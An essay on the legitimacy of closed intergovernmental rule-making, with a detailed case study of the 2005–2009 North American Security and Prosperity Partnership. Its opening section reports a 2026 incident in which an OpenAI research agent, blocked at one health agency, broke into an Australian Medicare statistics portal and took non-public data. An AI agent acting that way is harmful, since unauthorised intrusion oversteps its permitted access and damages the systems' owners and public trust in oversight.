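# Legitimacy in intergovernmental oversight of technology across borders, from North American regulation to frontier AI

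## What legitimacy means when governments coordinate

Governments coordinate their rules on technology because the companies, products and data they regulate cross borders, while each government's powers mostly stop at its own. Ministers and officials do most of this work, meeting their counterparts from other countries, agreeing on a common standard or a way of sharing information, and taking the result home. Legislatures (elected law-making bodies, such as the US Congress or the European Parliament) often learn of it afterwards, as do the companies, unions, researchers and civil society organisations affected by it. The problem of legitimacy is whether such a group of officials has any right to make rules for people who had no part in the process. This problem is old in trade and banking, and it now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

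An incident in Australia shows why one government cannot oversee these models alone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) was researching medical spending inside the US company OpenAI. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the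 breach nine days after the email.

The damage seems to have been small. The portal held only aggregate figures on healthcare use, according to the defence minister, Richard Marles, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A later government review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. It is more awkward that OpenAI could choose whether and when to tell anyone. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the "representatives of society need to make more decisions", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

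In November the Australian government promised mandatory incident reporting and an AI regulator with power to impose penalties, in a bill planned for 2027, as reported in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An Australian regulator could fine a US company for late notice, but it would find it much harder to inspect a training run in the United States without help from the US government. Other countries have an interest too. The Medicare breach became public after several others around the world, as Cyprus Mail reports, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents with their own agents. By September several heads of government, alarmed by the July breach of the developer platform Hugging Face, were already calling for common rules.

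Control by one government also has drawbacks for everyone else. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. Nobody involved in that decision was accountable to users in Canada or Kenya. Joint rules could in principle fix this, but only if the people affected have better access to the joint body than they had to the US government, which is far from guaranteed.

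### A right to rule, and a belief in that right

A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules for others, and in the sociological sense if those affected believe it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguish the two because a body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, people may distrust a well-designed regulator or not know it exists, and they may trust a badly designed one because nobody has looked at it closely.

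They care about the question because international bodies help governments restrain companies and criminals that escape national law by moving across borders, but also narrow the choices open to whole societies, including democratic ones. Anyone affected can reasonably ask what gives these bodies the right to do this.

One traditional view is that an intergovernmental decision is legitimate as long as enough governments consent to it under established procedures, as when the United Nations Security Council votes to authorise the use of force. This view assumes that a government fully represents its population. That is hard to accept for unelected governments and doubtful even for elected ones, since a minister can agree abroad to something that the legislature at home would have refused.

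The two senses of legitimacy also require different evidence. A street protest, a lost vote in parliament or a survey experiment can show what people believe about a body, but settling whether the body had the right to act requires an argument about what gives anyone that right. Case histories are therefore much better evidence of when a body lost acceptance than of whether it deserved to.

### Input, output and throughput

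In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave two reasons why people may accept a rule they dislike. The first is input legitimacy, which comes from who took part in making the rule or authorised it. A driver who voted against a new parking charge may still pay it without much complaint because the elected council passed it. The second is output legitimacy, which comes from the rule working. Airline passengers accept the decisions of aviation safety authorities whose members they couldn't name, because planes very rarely crash. Scharpf tied the two kinds of legitimacy to the old phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people".

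Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third type to Scharpf's input and output legitimacy. Throughput legitimacy depends on how a decision was made, between the election and the result. A builder who loses a public contract may accept the loss if the city published its criteria in advance, applied them to everyone and let her appeal. She had no vote on the contract and got nothing out of it, so neither input nor output legitimacy explains her acceptance. Schmidt describes throughput as governance "with" the people and judges it by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) also calls the three types political (input), procedural (throughput) and performance (output) legitimacy.

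The borders between the three are a bit fuzzy. If a government consults a trade union before drafting a rule, the union's role counts as input when it has a seat and a vote, but as throughput when officials only hear it out and publish a reply. Writers also draw the line in different places. Schmidt counts accountability as throughput, while others count it as input.

Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. People put up with a remote body that delivers, or with mediocre results from a government they chose. Good procedure, or throughput, does little to rescue a body that has no mandate or gets poor results, but Schmidt argues that oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased practices throw input and output into question as well. If that is right, secrecy is riskier for an international body than it looks, since a body with good results could still lose acceptance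 once people learn how it worked. The claim is about the European Union, though, and whether it applies to looser arrangements between governments is an empirical question.

A closed international body has little input legitimacy, so it usually justifies itself by its results. That works best where results are visible, as when an aviation authority can point to crash statistics. A body set up to prevent rare disasters has a harder time, because when no disaster happens, a sceptic can always say that none would have happened anyway.

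### The club model

Keohane and Nye's *Between Centralization and Fragmentation* (2001) gives the classic description of such closed cooperation, which it calls the club model. For much of the period after 1945, ministers who handled the same policy field in a fairly small number of mostly rich countries negotiated in private and then presented the outcome to their legislatures and publics. Trade ministers did this under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and finance ministers did it at the International Monetary Fund. Other ministers in the same government were also outsiders, so a labour or environment minister had little say in what the trade ministers agreed.

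Negotiating in private let ministers trade a concession on one product for a gain on another and bring home a package that was hard to take apart. But after the Kennedy Round of trade talks ended in 1967, the US Congress refused to carry out parts of the bargain, including a change in how customs officers valued certain chemicals. Other governments then wanted some assurance before they negotiated with the United States again. The negotiators had to reach terms with a legislature that could block their agreements. In 1974 Congress accepted the procedure later known as fast track, under which it gave up the right to amend trade agreements in exchange for a guaranteed vote on each one within a fixed time.

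Keohane and Nye judge the model's legitimacy by its inputs, mainly procedures for accountability, and its outputs, meaning its effectiveness. The model was effective for decades, but its accountability problem grew as non-governmental organisations began to challenge the clubs and democratic standards spread to places where nobody had applied them before. In *Siempre la misma canción*, Laura Macdonald and Jeffrey Ayres, who study North American politics, also argue that the model lost legitimacy after the Cold War, because civil society organisations and emerging states wanted to help make policy rather than just receive it.

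A regulator network is similar to the club but operates one level below ministers. Officials of several governments coordinate directly, without a treaty that creates an organisation. Much the same worry applies, perhaps more strongly, because officials are one step further from an election than ministers are.

Closed cooperation is not always bad for democracy. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2007), in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, argue that participating in multilateral institutions can improve democracy at home. In their view, constitutional democracy combines majority rule with ways to keep special interests in check, protect individuals and minorities from the majority, and make people reason together before they decide. An international commitment can serve all of these purposes. A trade agreement, for instance, may stop a small, well-organised industry from obtaining protection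 that every consumer pays for.

That argument depends largely on who the outsiders are. Keeping out an industry lobby may help the general public, but keeping out the legislature removes the body that is supposed to represent that public, and the defence by Keohane and colleagues is less reassuring in that case. In practice, a closed process can also include the lobby and exclude the legislature. Robert Keohane co-wrote both this defence and the account of the club's troubles. The two are compatible, because an institution can improve democracy inside its member states and still be hard for anyone to hold to account.

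### What each legal form leaves to the legislature

The legal form that governments choose largely determines how far a legislature is excluded. A treaty creates duties in international law, and a state usually binds itself by formally ratifying it, often after a vote of its legislature. An executive agreement, in American usage, is also binding in international law, but the president concludes it without the Senate procedure for treaties. A non-binding arrangement is a written commitment that creates no duty in international law. Most communiqués, declarations and memoranda of understanding are non-binding.

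In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and the House of Representatives has no vote. Because two thirds is a high bar, presidents make most binding agreements in other ways. Congress may approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1993 with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It may also authorise an agreement in advance by statute. The president may also rely on constitutional powers alone, without a vote in Congress.

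The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 gives Congress information about international agreements but no vote on them. It requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements other than treaties. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 made this a monthly duty and extended it to non-binding arrangements that are likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or that the leading members of the foreign affairs committees ask about in writing. The duty excludes non-binding arrangements that officials conclude under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exception could matter for AI, because a good part of the government's expertise in it is in those institutions.

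Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, authorises the negotiation, signature and conclusion of the EU's international agreements. The European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes certain kinds of agreement, including those that set up an institutional framework for cooperation, those with important budgetary implications and, most broadly, those in any field where Parliament legislates jointly with the Council under the ordinary procedure. The EU passed its AI Act under that procedure, so a treaty on the same subject would normally need Parliament's consent. In most other fields Parliament only gives an opinion. It gives none on agreements exclusively about foreign and security policy, though the other institutions must keep it informed at every stage.

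Article 218 has no procedure for non-binding arrangements. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on one such arrangement, a memorandum that the Commission had signed with Switzerland on its own authority, and held that the Commission had needed the Council's approval. The ruling protected the governments' role in the decision but gave Parliament no new powers.

In the United Kingdom, ministers negotiate and ratify treaties under powers inherited from the Crown. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires them to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons resolves against ratification in that time, the minister can explain why the treaty should still be ratified, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, in theory indefinitely. An objection by the House of Lords alone only obliges the minister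 to give reasons. But the Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, so ministers can ratify a treaty that the Commons has never debated or voted on. The Act also does not apply to arrangements that are non-binding in international law.

In all three places, the looser the form of an arrangement, the less the legislature generally has to approve. This is one reason governments in a hurry like non-binding arrangements, although there are more respectable reasons, such as a technology that changes faster than governments can amend a treaty. Legislatures keep one general safeguard, because ministers must still ask them for any new law or money needed to carry out the arrangement.

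The form that coordination takes also affects people outside the legislature. Macdonald and Ayres recount that people outside the business and political elite were offered little formal consultation on NAFTA. Still, the negotiation was public and high-level, which gave critics a target. Mexican and Canadian groups went to Washington to lobby Congress against the agreement because Congress would decide whether to approve it. Campaigners have very little to target when officials hold a series of meetings with no text to sign and no vote at the end.

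### Two negotiations at once

Leaving people out of a negotiation makes an agreement easier to reach but may make it harder to carry out. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this trade-off in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. The negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one level and, at the other, has to satisfy the people at home who can block the deal. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

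Suppose countries A and B want government inspectors to examine new AI models before release, and must agree on how many days the inspectors get. A's minister can accept 10 to 60 days, and B's can accept 30 to 90. The ranges overlap between 30 and 60, and the ministers sign an agreement for 45. But nobody consulted A's legislature, which has to fund A's inspectors. It is worried about delays for local companies and will pay for inspections of at most 35 days, so it votes the budget down, and B is left with a signed agreement that A can't carry out.

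If the legislature had been involved from the start, A's real range would have been 10 to 35 days. The talks would have been slower and B would have liked the outcome less, but a deal between 30 and 35 days would have worked. Ministers bargaining by themselves had no particular reason to look there. If the legislature's limit were 20 days instead, the ranges would not overlap, and involving it would leave nothing to sign. Excluding it would still produce a signed agreement, but no inspections.

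The result reverses if A's inspectors already have their budget and legal powers, because the legislature then has nothing to refuse and the 45 days stand even if it objects. On this model, excluding a party harms the agreement when that party controls something the agreement depends on. The party could also be a court or a company with sole access to an unreleased model, since either can block an inspection quite effectively.

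The ranges in the example are more rigid than real ones. A minister might win over the legislature with a concession on another matter. Signing an agreement can also change minds, because rejecting it embarrasses the country in a way that criticising a draft does not. A minister who signs before seeking approval therefore takes a risk, but it sometimes works. Putnam also pointed out that a strict legislature can help its own negotiator. In the example, A's minister can truthfully tell B that the legislature would reject anything above 35 days.

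More fundamentally, the two-level game includes only people with the power to block an agreement. It leaves out groups that have an excellent claim to a say but no means of stopping anything. The model can help explain why agreements fail in execution, but not whether a body has the right to make rules.

### Legitimacy without credibility

A commitment is credible when others expect it to be carried out and to outlast the government that made it. Credibility is different from legitimacy, though people often confuse the two. A pact between two dictators can be entirely credible and have little or no legitimacy. Agreements can also have legitimacy without credibility, and the Iran nuclear deal comes close to that.

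In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments, neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, so it never asked the Senate for consent. Congress did pass a law giving itself time to review the deal. Majorities in both houses opposed it, but opponents in the Senate got only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to force a vote on disapproval. Months earlier, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

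The Iran nuclear deal was widely accepted outside the United States. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously. The International Atomic Energy Agency was responsible for verification, which means checking as an outside party that a state or company does what it has promised, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States anyway and restored the sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom said they regretted the decision and remained in the deal. They still regarded it as legitimate but could no longer expect the United States to stick to it.

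A missing Senate vote may not explain why an agreement fails to last, because the United States has also left a treaty that the Senate approved. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, giving up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it in 1988 by 93 votes to 5, about as much legislative consent as any agreement gets. The Trump administration gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the United States left in August without a Senate vote. The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one, and presidents have long treated withdrawal as their own decision.

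The two withdrawals had different causes. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, and its NATO allies came to agree. Nobody had a comparable case against Iran in 2018. The INF Treaty also lasted 31 years, while US participation in the Iran deal lasted less than three. Perhaps the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty made it politically harder to leave, but two examples can't establish that, and the other side's behaviour and the outcome of the next election plainly mattered too. The examples show only that legislative consent doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last.

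### Five questions for any case of exclusion

When a closed body fails, its critics tend to blame secrecy, and sometimes they are right. The examples above suggest five questions for testing that explanation.

1. Whom did the governments leave out, and from what? A legislature that receives a finished text and can reject it is in a different position from a union that never hears about the meeting.
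2. Who objected, and why? Some people object to the closed door and others to what was agreed behind it. The second group has every reason to talk about the door as well, because complaints about procedure attract allies who don't care about the substance.
3. What power did the objectors use? It might be a vote, a budget, a lawsuit, public protest or plain refusal to cooperate. If they had no such power and the body fell anyway, the cause probably lies somewhere else.
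4. What followed? The body may have collapsed, lost a vote, revised its procedures or carried on as before. The order of events counts too, since an objection that came after the decline began can't have started it.
5. What else could explain the outcome? A new government may have wanted to drop its predecessor's projects, a partner may have broken its promises, or the body may simply have achieved too little for anyone to defend it. If the same thing would probably have happened with the legislature in the room, then exclusion was not the main cause, however much people resented it.

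## The Security and Prosperity Partnership of North America, 2005–2009

The Security and Prosperity Partnership of North America was a programme of talks in which officials from the United States, Canada and Mexico tried to align their countries' regulations and border security. President George W. Bush, Prime Minister Paul Martin and President Vicente Fox launched it in Waco, Texas, in March 2005, and it never needed approval from any legislature. Their successors had let it lapse by August 2009.

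In *Negotiating North America*, Anderson and Sands (2007) describe the design in detail and argue that leaving out the US Congress was a serious and foreseeable mistake. They wrote while the partnership was still running and wanted it to succeed, so their criticism can't be attributed to hostility. Their sympathies may, however, have made them a little impatient with the partnership's opponents.

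### How the partnership worked

The partnership took over unfinished work from two earlier projects. NAFTA had created more than 30 working groups and committees in which officials looked for differences in standards that made trade needlessly expensive. Some of these groups met for years, some finished their lists and stopped meeting, and a few never met. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States agreed on a 30-point border plan with Canada and a 22-point plan with Mexico. By late 2004 officials had carried out much of both plans and had no procedure for adding new points.

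At Waco the three leaders put ministers in charge and gave them three months to list the most pressing obstacles to trade and security. On the US side, Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez ran the prosperity half and Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff ran the security half, while Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advised on both. Canada and Mexico appointed rough equivalents. In June 2005 the ministers reported more than 300 items, which they divided among 20 working groups of officials, ten for each half.

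The work then went to specialists. If each country required a slightly different crash test for cars, for example, vehicle safety officials from the three governments would compare the tests, work out whether one country could accept another's results, and change whatever their existing powers let them change. They reported to the ministers, who reported to the leaders at an annual summit. The items ranged from shared laundry symbols on clothing labels to compatible standards for screening travellers. Each item had a target date. The quick ones formed an "early harvest", and the most ambitious could take several years.

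The partnership was neither a treaty nor a signed agreement, and it contained no binding commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security and Prosperity Partnership of North America* (2010), a briefing for members of Congress. Its designers also didn't intend it to lead to a treaty or an executive agreement. US officials could use only powers that the president and the agencies already held under the Constitution or earlier laws. A regulator could change a rule that Congress had left to the regulator's discretion, but could not override a statute or spend money that Congress had not approved.

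The Partnership applied the trade ministers' old club model at the level of officials, with no final text to submit for approval at home. The Case-Zablocki Act did not help Congress, because in 2005 it covered only binding agreements.

### Why the governments wanted technical talks

One reason was the imbalance of power between the three countries. The United States produced 88.4 per cent of their combined economic output and had 68.6 per cent of their people. The Canadian and Mexican governments faced an outcry whenever they appeared to give in to Washington, so US pressure often produced only minimal concessions. The Bush administration hoped that specialists, such as engineers discussing crash tests, would judge a proposal on its merits rather than by which country had made it. The open-ended agenda also encouraged cooperation, since Canada could give way on one item in the hope of getting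 something back the following year.

The administration also wanted to stay out of trade politics. In 2005 it was struggling to get Congress to approve a free trade agreement with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, which eventually passed the House of Representatives by 217 votes to 215. A new North American trade agreement would have reopened the quarrel over NAFTA. Talks about standards needed no vote and looked like a way to avoid that quarrel.

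These are respectable reasons. Many of the 300 items were dull, and a debate in Congress would probably have added little to the choice of laundry symbols. But a question that is technical for the people working on it can still be political for the people it affects. Engineers may see the sharing of airline passengers' details between governments as a database problem, but it also affects the passengers' privacy. The partnership applied the same closed procedure to items like this as it did to purely technical ones.

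### A seat for companies

The Waco design gave no formal role to Congress or to any organised group outside government. This was a step backwards by the standards of US trade policy. The Trade Act of 1974, which introduced fast track, also set up a committee to advise the president on trade negotiations, with members from industry, labour, agriculture, small business, environmental groups and consumers. More specialised committees followed, and by 2002 Congress had set legal rules for how and when negotiators had to consult. The partnership was not formally a trade negotiation, so its designers could leave this out. The ministers' report of June 2005 did mention round tables with affected groups and briefings for legislatures, but Anderson and Sands found it unclear how much consultation had taken place.

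Companies were the first to gain access to the partnership. In January 2006 the delivery company United Parcel Service and two business organisations began a series of meetings about how the private sector could take part. Two months later Bush, Fox and Canada's new prime minister, Stephen Harper, met in Cancún. Progress had been slower than the leaders had hoped, and they wanted business support to speed it up. They created the North American Competitiveness Council to advise the ministers and the working groups.

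The Council's US section had an executive committee of 15 large companies, including Chevron, Ford, Lockheed Martin and Wal-Mart. The Canadian government picked senior corporate leaders for its section, most of them chief executives, and the Mexican section combined heads of large firms with heads of business associations. Business lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce ran two of the three national secretariats. An advisory committee of more than 300 members let smaller companies contribute, but its members too came from companies, trade associations and chambers of commerce. Unions, environmental organisations and consumer groups had no comparable body.

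In February 2007 the Council gave the ministers more than 50 recommendations, 15 of them for action that year. By Anderson and Sands's count, the leaders directly addressed five of the 15 at their next summit, in August at Montebello, Quebec. These concerned emergency and pandemic planning, a framework for regulatory cooperation, the use of international technical standards, a strategy on intellectual property, and counterfeiting. The count rises to seven with simpler NAFTA rules of origin and certification, which the three countries' trade ministers had taken up at their own meeting a week earlier.

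"Addressed" somewhat overstates what was done. The pandemic plan was detailed, but the regulatory framework was voluntary and left each country's powers as they were. The US had already broken off talks with Canada in April 2007 on one of the Council's priorities, a trial in which customs officers would clear goods before they reached the land border. It did so because Canadian law would have limited how US officers could search and fingerprint people on Canadian soil.

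The summit passed over more than half of what companies most wanted that year, so companies did not control the agenda. Anderson and Sands think the Council did well because it delivered practical proposals on time and published them. But a group can have privileged access without getting what it wants. A union that objects to a change in transport rules wants to say so before officials decide, and Chevron and Ford's disappointment does not give it that chance.

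Admitting only companies may even have been worse than admitting nobody. Until Cancún, the governments could tell a union or an environmental group that only regulators took part in the talks. Anderson and Sands believe the selective invitation further eroded confidence in the partnership. They had watched the process closely, but they cite no survey or other measure of confidence, so this is a judgement rather than a finding.

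### Rumours and real objections

Critics on the left and right opposed the partnership for largely different reasons. On the left, groups such as Public Citizen in the United States and the Council of Canadians saw it as an extension of NAFTA that companies were steering in private. Some Canadians feared that their country would lose control of its water. Critics on the right feared a loss of national sovereignty. The writer Jerome Corsi warned that the United States would merge with Mexico and Canada, and rumours spread of a "North American Union" with its own currency, the "Amero", and a 12-lane "NAFTA Superhighway" running from Mexico to Canada.

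The partnership had no such plans. The Congressional Research Service explained that no agency had the legal authority or money to build the highway, and that even a customs union would have required the approval of Congress. But the rumours had some basis in other groups' proposals and projects. In May 2005, two months after Waco, a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and its Canadian and Mexican partners called for a customs union and a common security perimeter by 2010. It presented the idea as building on what the leaders had just agreed. An economist had proposed the Amero in a 1999 paper for Canada's Fraser Institute, and Texas was separately planning an enormous toll road.

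Someone who read these proposals and then learned that officials from three governments were meeting in private could easily think the officials were carrying them out. The governments added to the confusion by paying three research institutes to study the future of North America up to 2025 in workshops that were also private.

Anderson and Sands call the most extreme charges baseless but blame the secrecy for part of the damage. Groups that agreed on nothing else could all demand more information and ask for the talks to slow down or stop until they got it. This seems right but incomplete, because openness does not reliably prevent rumours. Congress debated NAFTA at length and voted on it in public, yet many Americans still thought it threatened their sovereignty.

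### The House vote of July 2007

On 24 July 2007 Duncan Hunter, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual bill that funds the US Department of Transportation. The amendment, which he had written with Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, would have barred officials from using money in the bill "to participate in a working group pursuant to the Security and Prosperity Partnership".

In the short debate recorded in the Congressional Record (2007), Hunter spoke mainly about the 12-lane highway, which he understood to be part of the partnership's plans, and about the thousands of trucks that would use it with hardly any inspection. He wanted the administration to consult Congress before going further. Kaptur shared his worries about trucks and also worried about jobs lost to Mexico. But she told the House that one of her main reasons was that the administration refused to report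 on the talks or answer members' inquiries about them.

Joe Knollenberg, a Republican from Michigan, replied that the bill contained no money for this "mythical" road. He said the ban would stop years of joint work on the bridge between Detroit and Windsor, the busiest crossing on the Canadian border. John Olver, the Democrat in charge of the bill, said he would reluctantly vote against the amendment because it might accidentally end useful work. Neither man defended the way the administration had treated Congress. The House passed the amendment 362 to 63, according to Anderson and Sands.

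The amendment passed by a very wide margin, with support from both parties. A member could have voted for it out of belief in the superhighway, dislike of NAFTA, irritation with an unpopular president or a sincere wish for answers, and the tally doesn't separate these motives. Voting for it also committed members to little, since it affected only one department and they knew the Senate could still remove the clause. The vote is good evidence that the partnership had very few committed supporters in the House, but weaker evidence that this was because it excluded Congress.

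The amendment apparently never became law. The Senate had not approved it when Anderson and Sands assessed its chances, and they doubted that it would survive negotiations between the two houses. In December 2007 Congress folded the transport bill into a much larger spending law. Such a ban would belong in the general provisions for transport and housing in the House Appropriations Committee's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* (2008), but it isn't there. Those provisions do include two other amendments that the House accepted on the same day as the ban, both concerning immigrants without permission to work, so negotiators probably dropped the ban.

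Even so, the vote mattered because the partnership relied on Congress leaving it alone. Congress could add a similar ban every year to the funding bill of any department involved. Anderson and Sands expected the members who controlled the budget to search for the partnership's costs, even if departments gave them innocuous labels.

### Montebello and the end

The leaders met at Montebello four weeks after the vote. When journalists asked about the critics, Harper joked about superhighways that might be "inter-planetary". Felipe Calderón, who had succeeded Fox in December 2006, said that some of the myths were funnier than others and that the talks concerned common-sense matters such as standards for chocolates and medicines. Bush complained of scare tactics and called the difference between the meetings and what people said about them "quite comical".

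The jokes were about the silliest accusation, the superhighway, and did not address Kaptur's better complaint that inquiries had gone unanswered. Her complaint did not depend on whether a superhighway was planned, and the partnership could have resolved it by answering the inquiries.

The leaders did make one concession, a new Regulatory Cooperation Framework that set out publicly how the working groups were to handle standards and promised more openness when regulators drafted rules. Anderson and Sands thought this could be the summit's greatest achievement if officials followed it. But the leaders gave Congress no formal role and created no counterpart to the Competitiveness Council for unions or environmental groups.

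In April 2008 Bush hosted his last summit with Harper and Calderón, in New Orleans, where the leaders told their ministers to continue work in five areas, including border security and product safety. Barack Obama became president in January 2009. When he met Harper and Calderón in Guadalajara that August, the three agreed to keep cooperating on several of the same problems but did not mention continuing the partnership. Its US website became an archive. No law or treaty had created the partnership, so there was nothing to repeal.

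### Anderson and Sands's diagnosis

Anderson and Sands judge the partnership on three difficulties that any US negotiator faces: Congress, organised interests, and the imbalance with smaller partners. They think it handled the imbalance reasonably well, at least on economic matters, but handled Congress and organised interests badly.

Congress has constitutional authority over foreign trade and controls the money for border security. Members also hear quickly from voters about Canada and Mexico, because nearly 40 per cent of Americans live in a state that borders one of them. An administration that kept Congress out of such talks could therefore expect it to intervene. Anderson and Sands considered congressional hostility the biggest threat to the partnership and thought it would almost certainly fail in the United States without changes. They believed that by 2007 it was too late to win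 Congress over with occasional briefings for committee chairs, and that the governments might have to start again under another name, with Congress involved from the beginning.

Anderson and Sands wanted to extend the Competitiveness Council's model to other organised interests rather than abolish it. These groups would have similar advisory bodies, at their own expense, and the governments would ask them for recommendations as they did the Council. Some organisations would refuse to take part, as they had in earlier trade talks, but that would at least be their own choice.

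The Bush administration's answer to the complaint about Congress was that the partnership gave officials no new powers, so every agency remained subject to the same laws and congressional committees as before. If the Department of Transportation changed a safety standard after talking to Canada, the relevant committees could question it about that change as they could about any other. US agencies also generally have to publish a draft regulation and invite comments before adopting it, wherever the idea came from. Anderson and Sands accept much of this, writing that the partnership was not subverting democracy and that the administration could claim, with some justification, to be carrying out existing law.

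The defence is strongest on normative legitimacy, the right to act. Legislatures routinely delegate technical decisions to officials. If the partnership had consisted only of US officials calling Canadian colleagues before making such decisions, it would be hard to argue that Congress had lost anything.

In practice, the existing committees could supervise parts of the partnership but not the whole. One committee might learn about food standards and another about cargo inspections, but only the leaders, ministers and a few White House staff could see how concessions on one might relate to progress on the other, a link the partnership made deliberately. Ordinary oversight also depends on agencies answering questions, and Kaptur told the House that they had not. If she was right, the administration was relying on a safeguard that it was weakening. Congress still had its budget power and used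 it, so the safeguard did work to some extent. But a ban on all participation is a crude measure, and members chose it partly because they had no better one.

### What else could have ended it

The partnership's meager results are the most serious rival explanation. In August 2006 the ministers' progress report listed the overwhelming majority of items as "initiated" or "on track". Many of the finished items predated the partnership. For example, officials presented a revision of NAFTA's rules of origin as one of its successes, although it was the third such revision under a procedure that dated from 1994. Much of the rest involved only the United States and Canada. Anderson and Sands concede that the partnership could have answered its critics more easily if it had achieved more. It needed visible results because it had so little input legitimacy.

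However, the exclusion partly caused the weak results. Officials could do only what existing statutes and budgets allowed. That was enough for the early harvest, but the larger items often needed new laws or money from Congress, and nobody had asked Congress for them. This is the problem that the two-level game describes. But the exclusion does not explain every failure. The customs trial with Canada broke down over fingerprints and searches, and involving Congress would not obviously have helped.

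The record of the NAFTA working groups is also evidence against blaming Congress for all of the partnership's problems. Unlike the partnership, the groups had a mandate in an agreement that all three legislatures had approved, yet many of them stalled. Legislative approval kept the groups in place, but it could not make busy officials interested in meeting. The partnership's designers had noticed this, so they turned to presidents and prime ministers for momentum.

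The weakness of that solution was that the partnership had no budget line, permanent secretariat or legal timetable, so its progress depended on the leaders' attention. It survived two changes of leader, when Harper replaced a government he had spent years opposing and when Calderón succeeded Fox. It did not survive the change in Washington, which had proposed the design and mattered most to its success. The lack of a treaty can't fully explain this, because the Basel Committee, a closed network of bank regulators, has lasted since 1974 without one. The Committee's members, however, work in institutions that stay in place when presidents change.

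Obama may simply not have wanted to continue his predecessor's project. New presidents often discard old labels and keep much of the work, and the Guadalajara summit fits that pattern. But there is some evidence that the partnership's exclusion of the public influenced him. In a Dallas Morning News article in February 2008, as a candidate, he promised annual meetings with the leaders of Canada and Mexico that would be more transparent than Bush's, with citizens, unions, companies and non-governmental organisations helping to set the agenda. Candidates often promise more transparency than the incumbent, but the article still suggests that by 2008 this exclusion had given politicians a reason to distance themselves from the partnership.

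The rumours clearly supplied some of the material for Hunter's speech and probably influenced some of the 362 votes. But the amendment apparently did not become law, and the working groups continued for another year and a half, so neither the rumours nor the vote directly stopped the partnership.

More plausibly, exclusion made the partnership easy to abandon. No member of Congress had voted for it or had a programme to protect. Unions and environmental groups had no stake in it, and even the wider US business community, by Anderson and Sands's account, was close to indifferent. A new president with no attachment to it could therefore drop it without a fight. A popular or productive partnership might have survived the same exclusion, and a more open one with the same meagre results might well have disappeared too. To their credit, Anderson and Sands predicted trouble before it came, but they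 also foresaw that the next president might drop the partnership for reasons of his own, and the outcome fits both predictions.

### A successor with more consultation

Much of the regulatory work soon resumed in another form. In February 2011 Obama and Harper created the US-Canada Regulatory Cooperation Council. Like the SPP, it was a non-binding arrangement between executives that Congress never voted on. The United States had already set up a separate council with Mexico. Border security went into its own plan, so disputes over issues such as fingerprinting no longer had to delay regulatory agreements on products such as car parts.

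The two governments did more to involve people outside government this time. They invited written comments from the public in 2011, before settling the agenda, and published a joint action plan with 29 initiatives that December. In January 2012 regulators presented their work plans at a meeting in Washington that outside groups could attend. A further plan, in 2014, committed agencies to regular contact with interested groups. These steps did not guarantee balance, because open invitations tend to attract whoever has staff to answer them, which on product standards usually means companies and trade associations. But a union or consumer group that wanted to comment could at least find out what was under discussion and whom to write to.

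The United States and Canada reaffirmed the Regulatory Cooperation Council in a memorandum in June 2018, under Donald Trump and Justin Trudeau, after both its founders had left office. By then the council had run for more than seven years, compared with a little over four for the partnership, and had survived a change of president in Washington, which the partnership did not. It also provoked no opposition comparable to the Hunter-Kaptur amendment.

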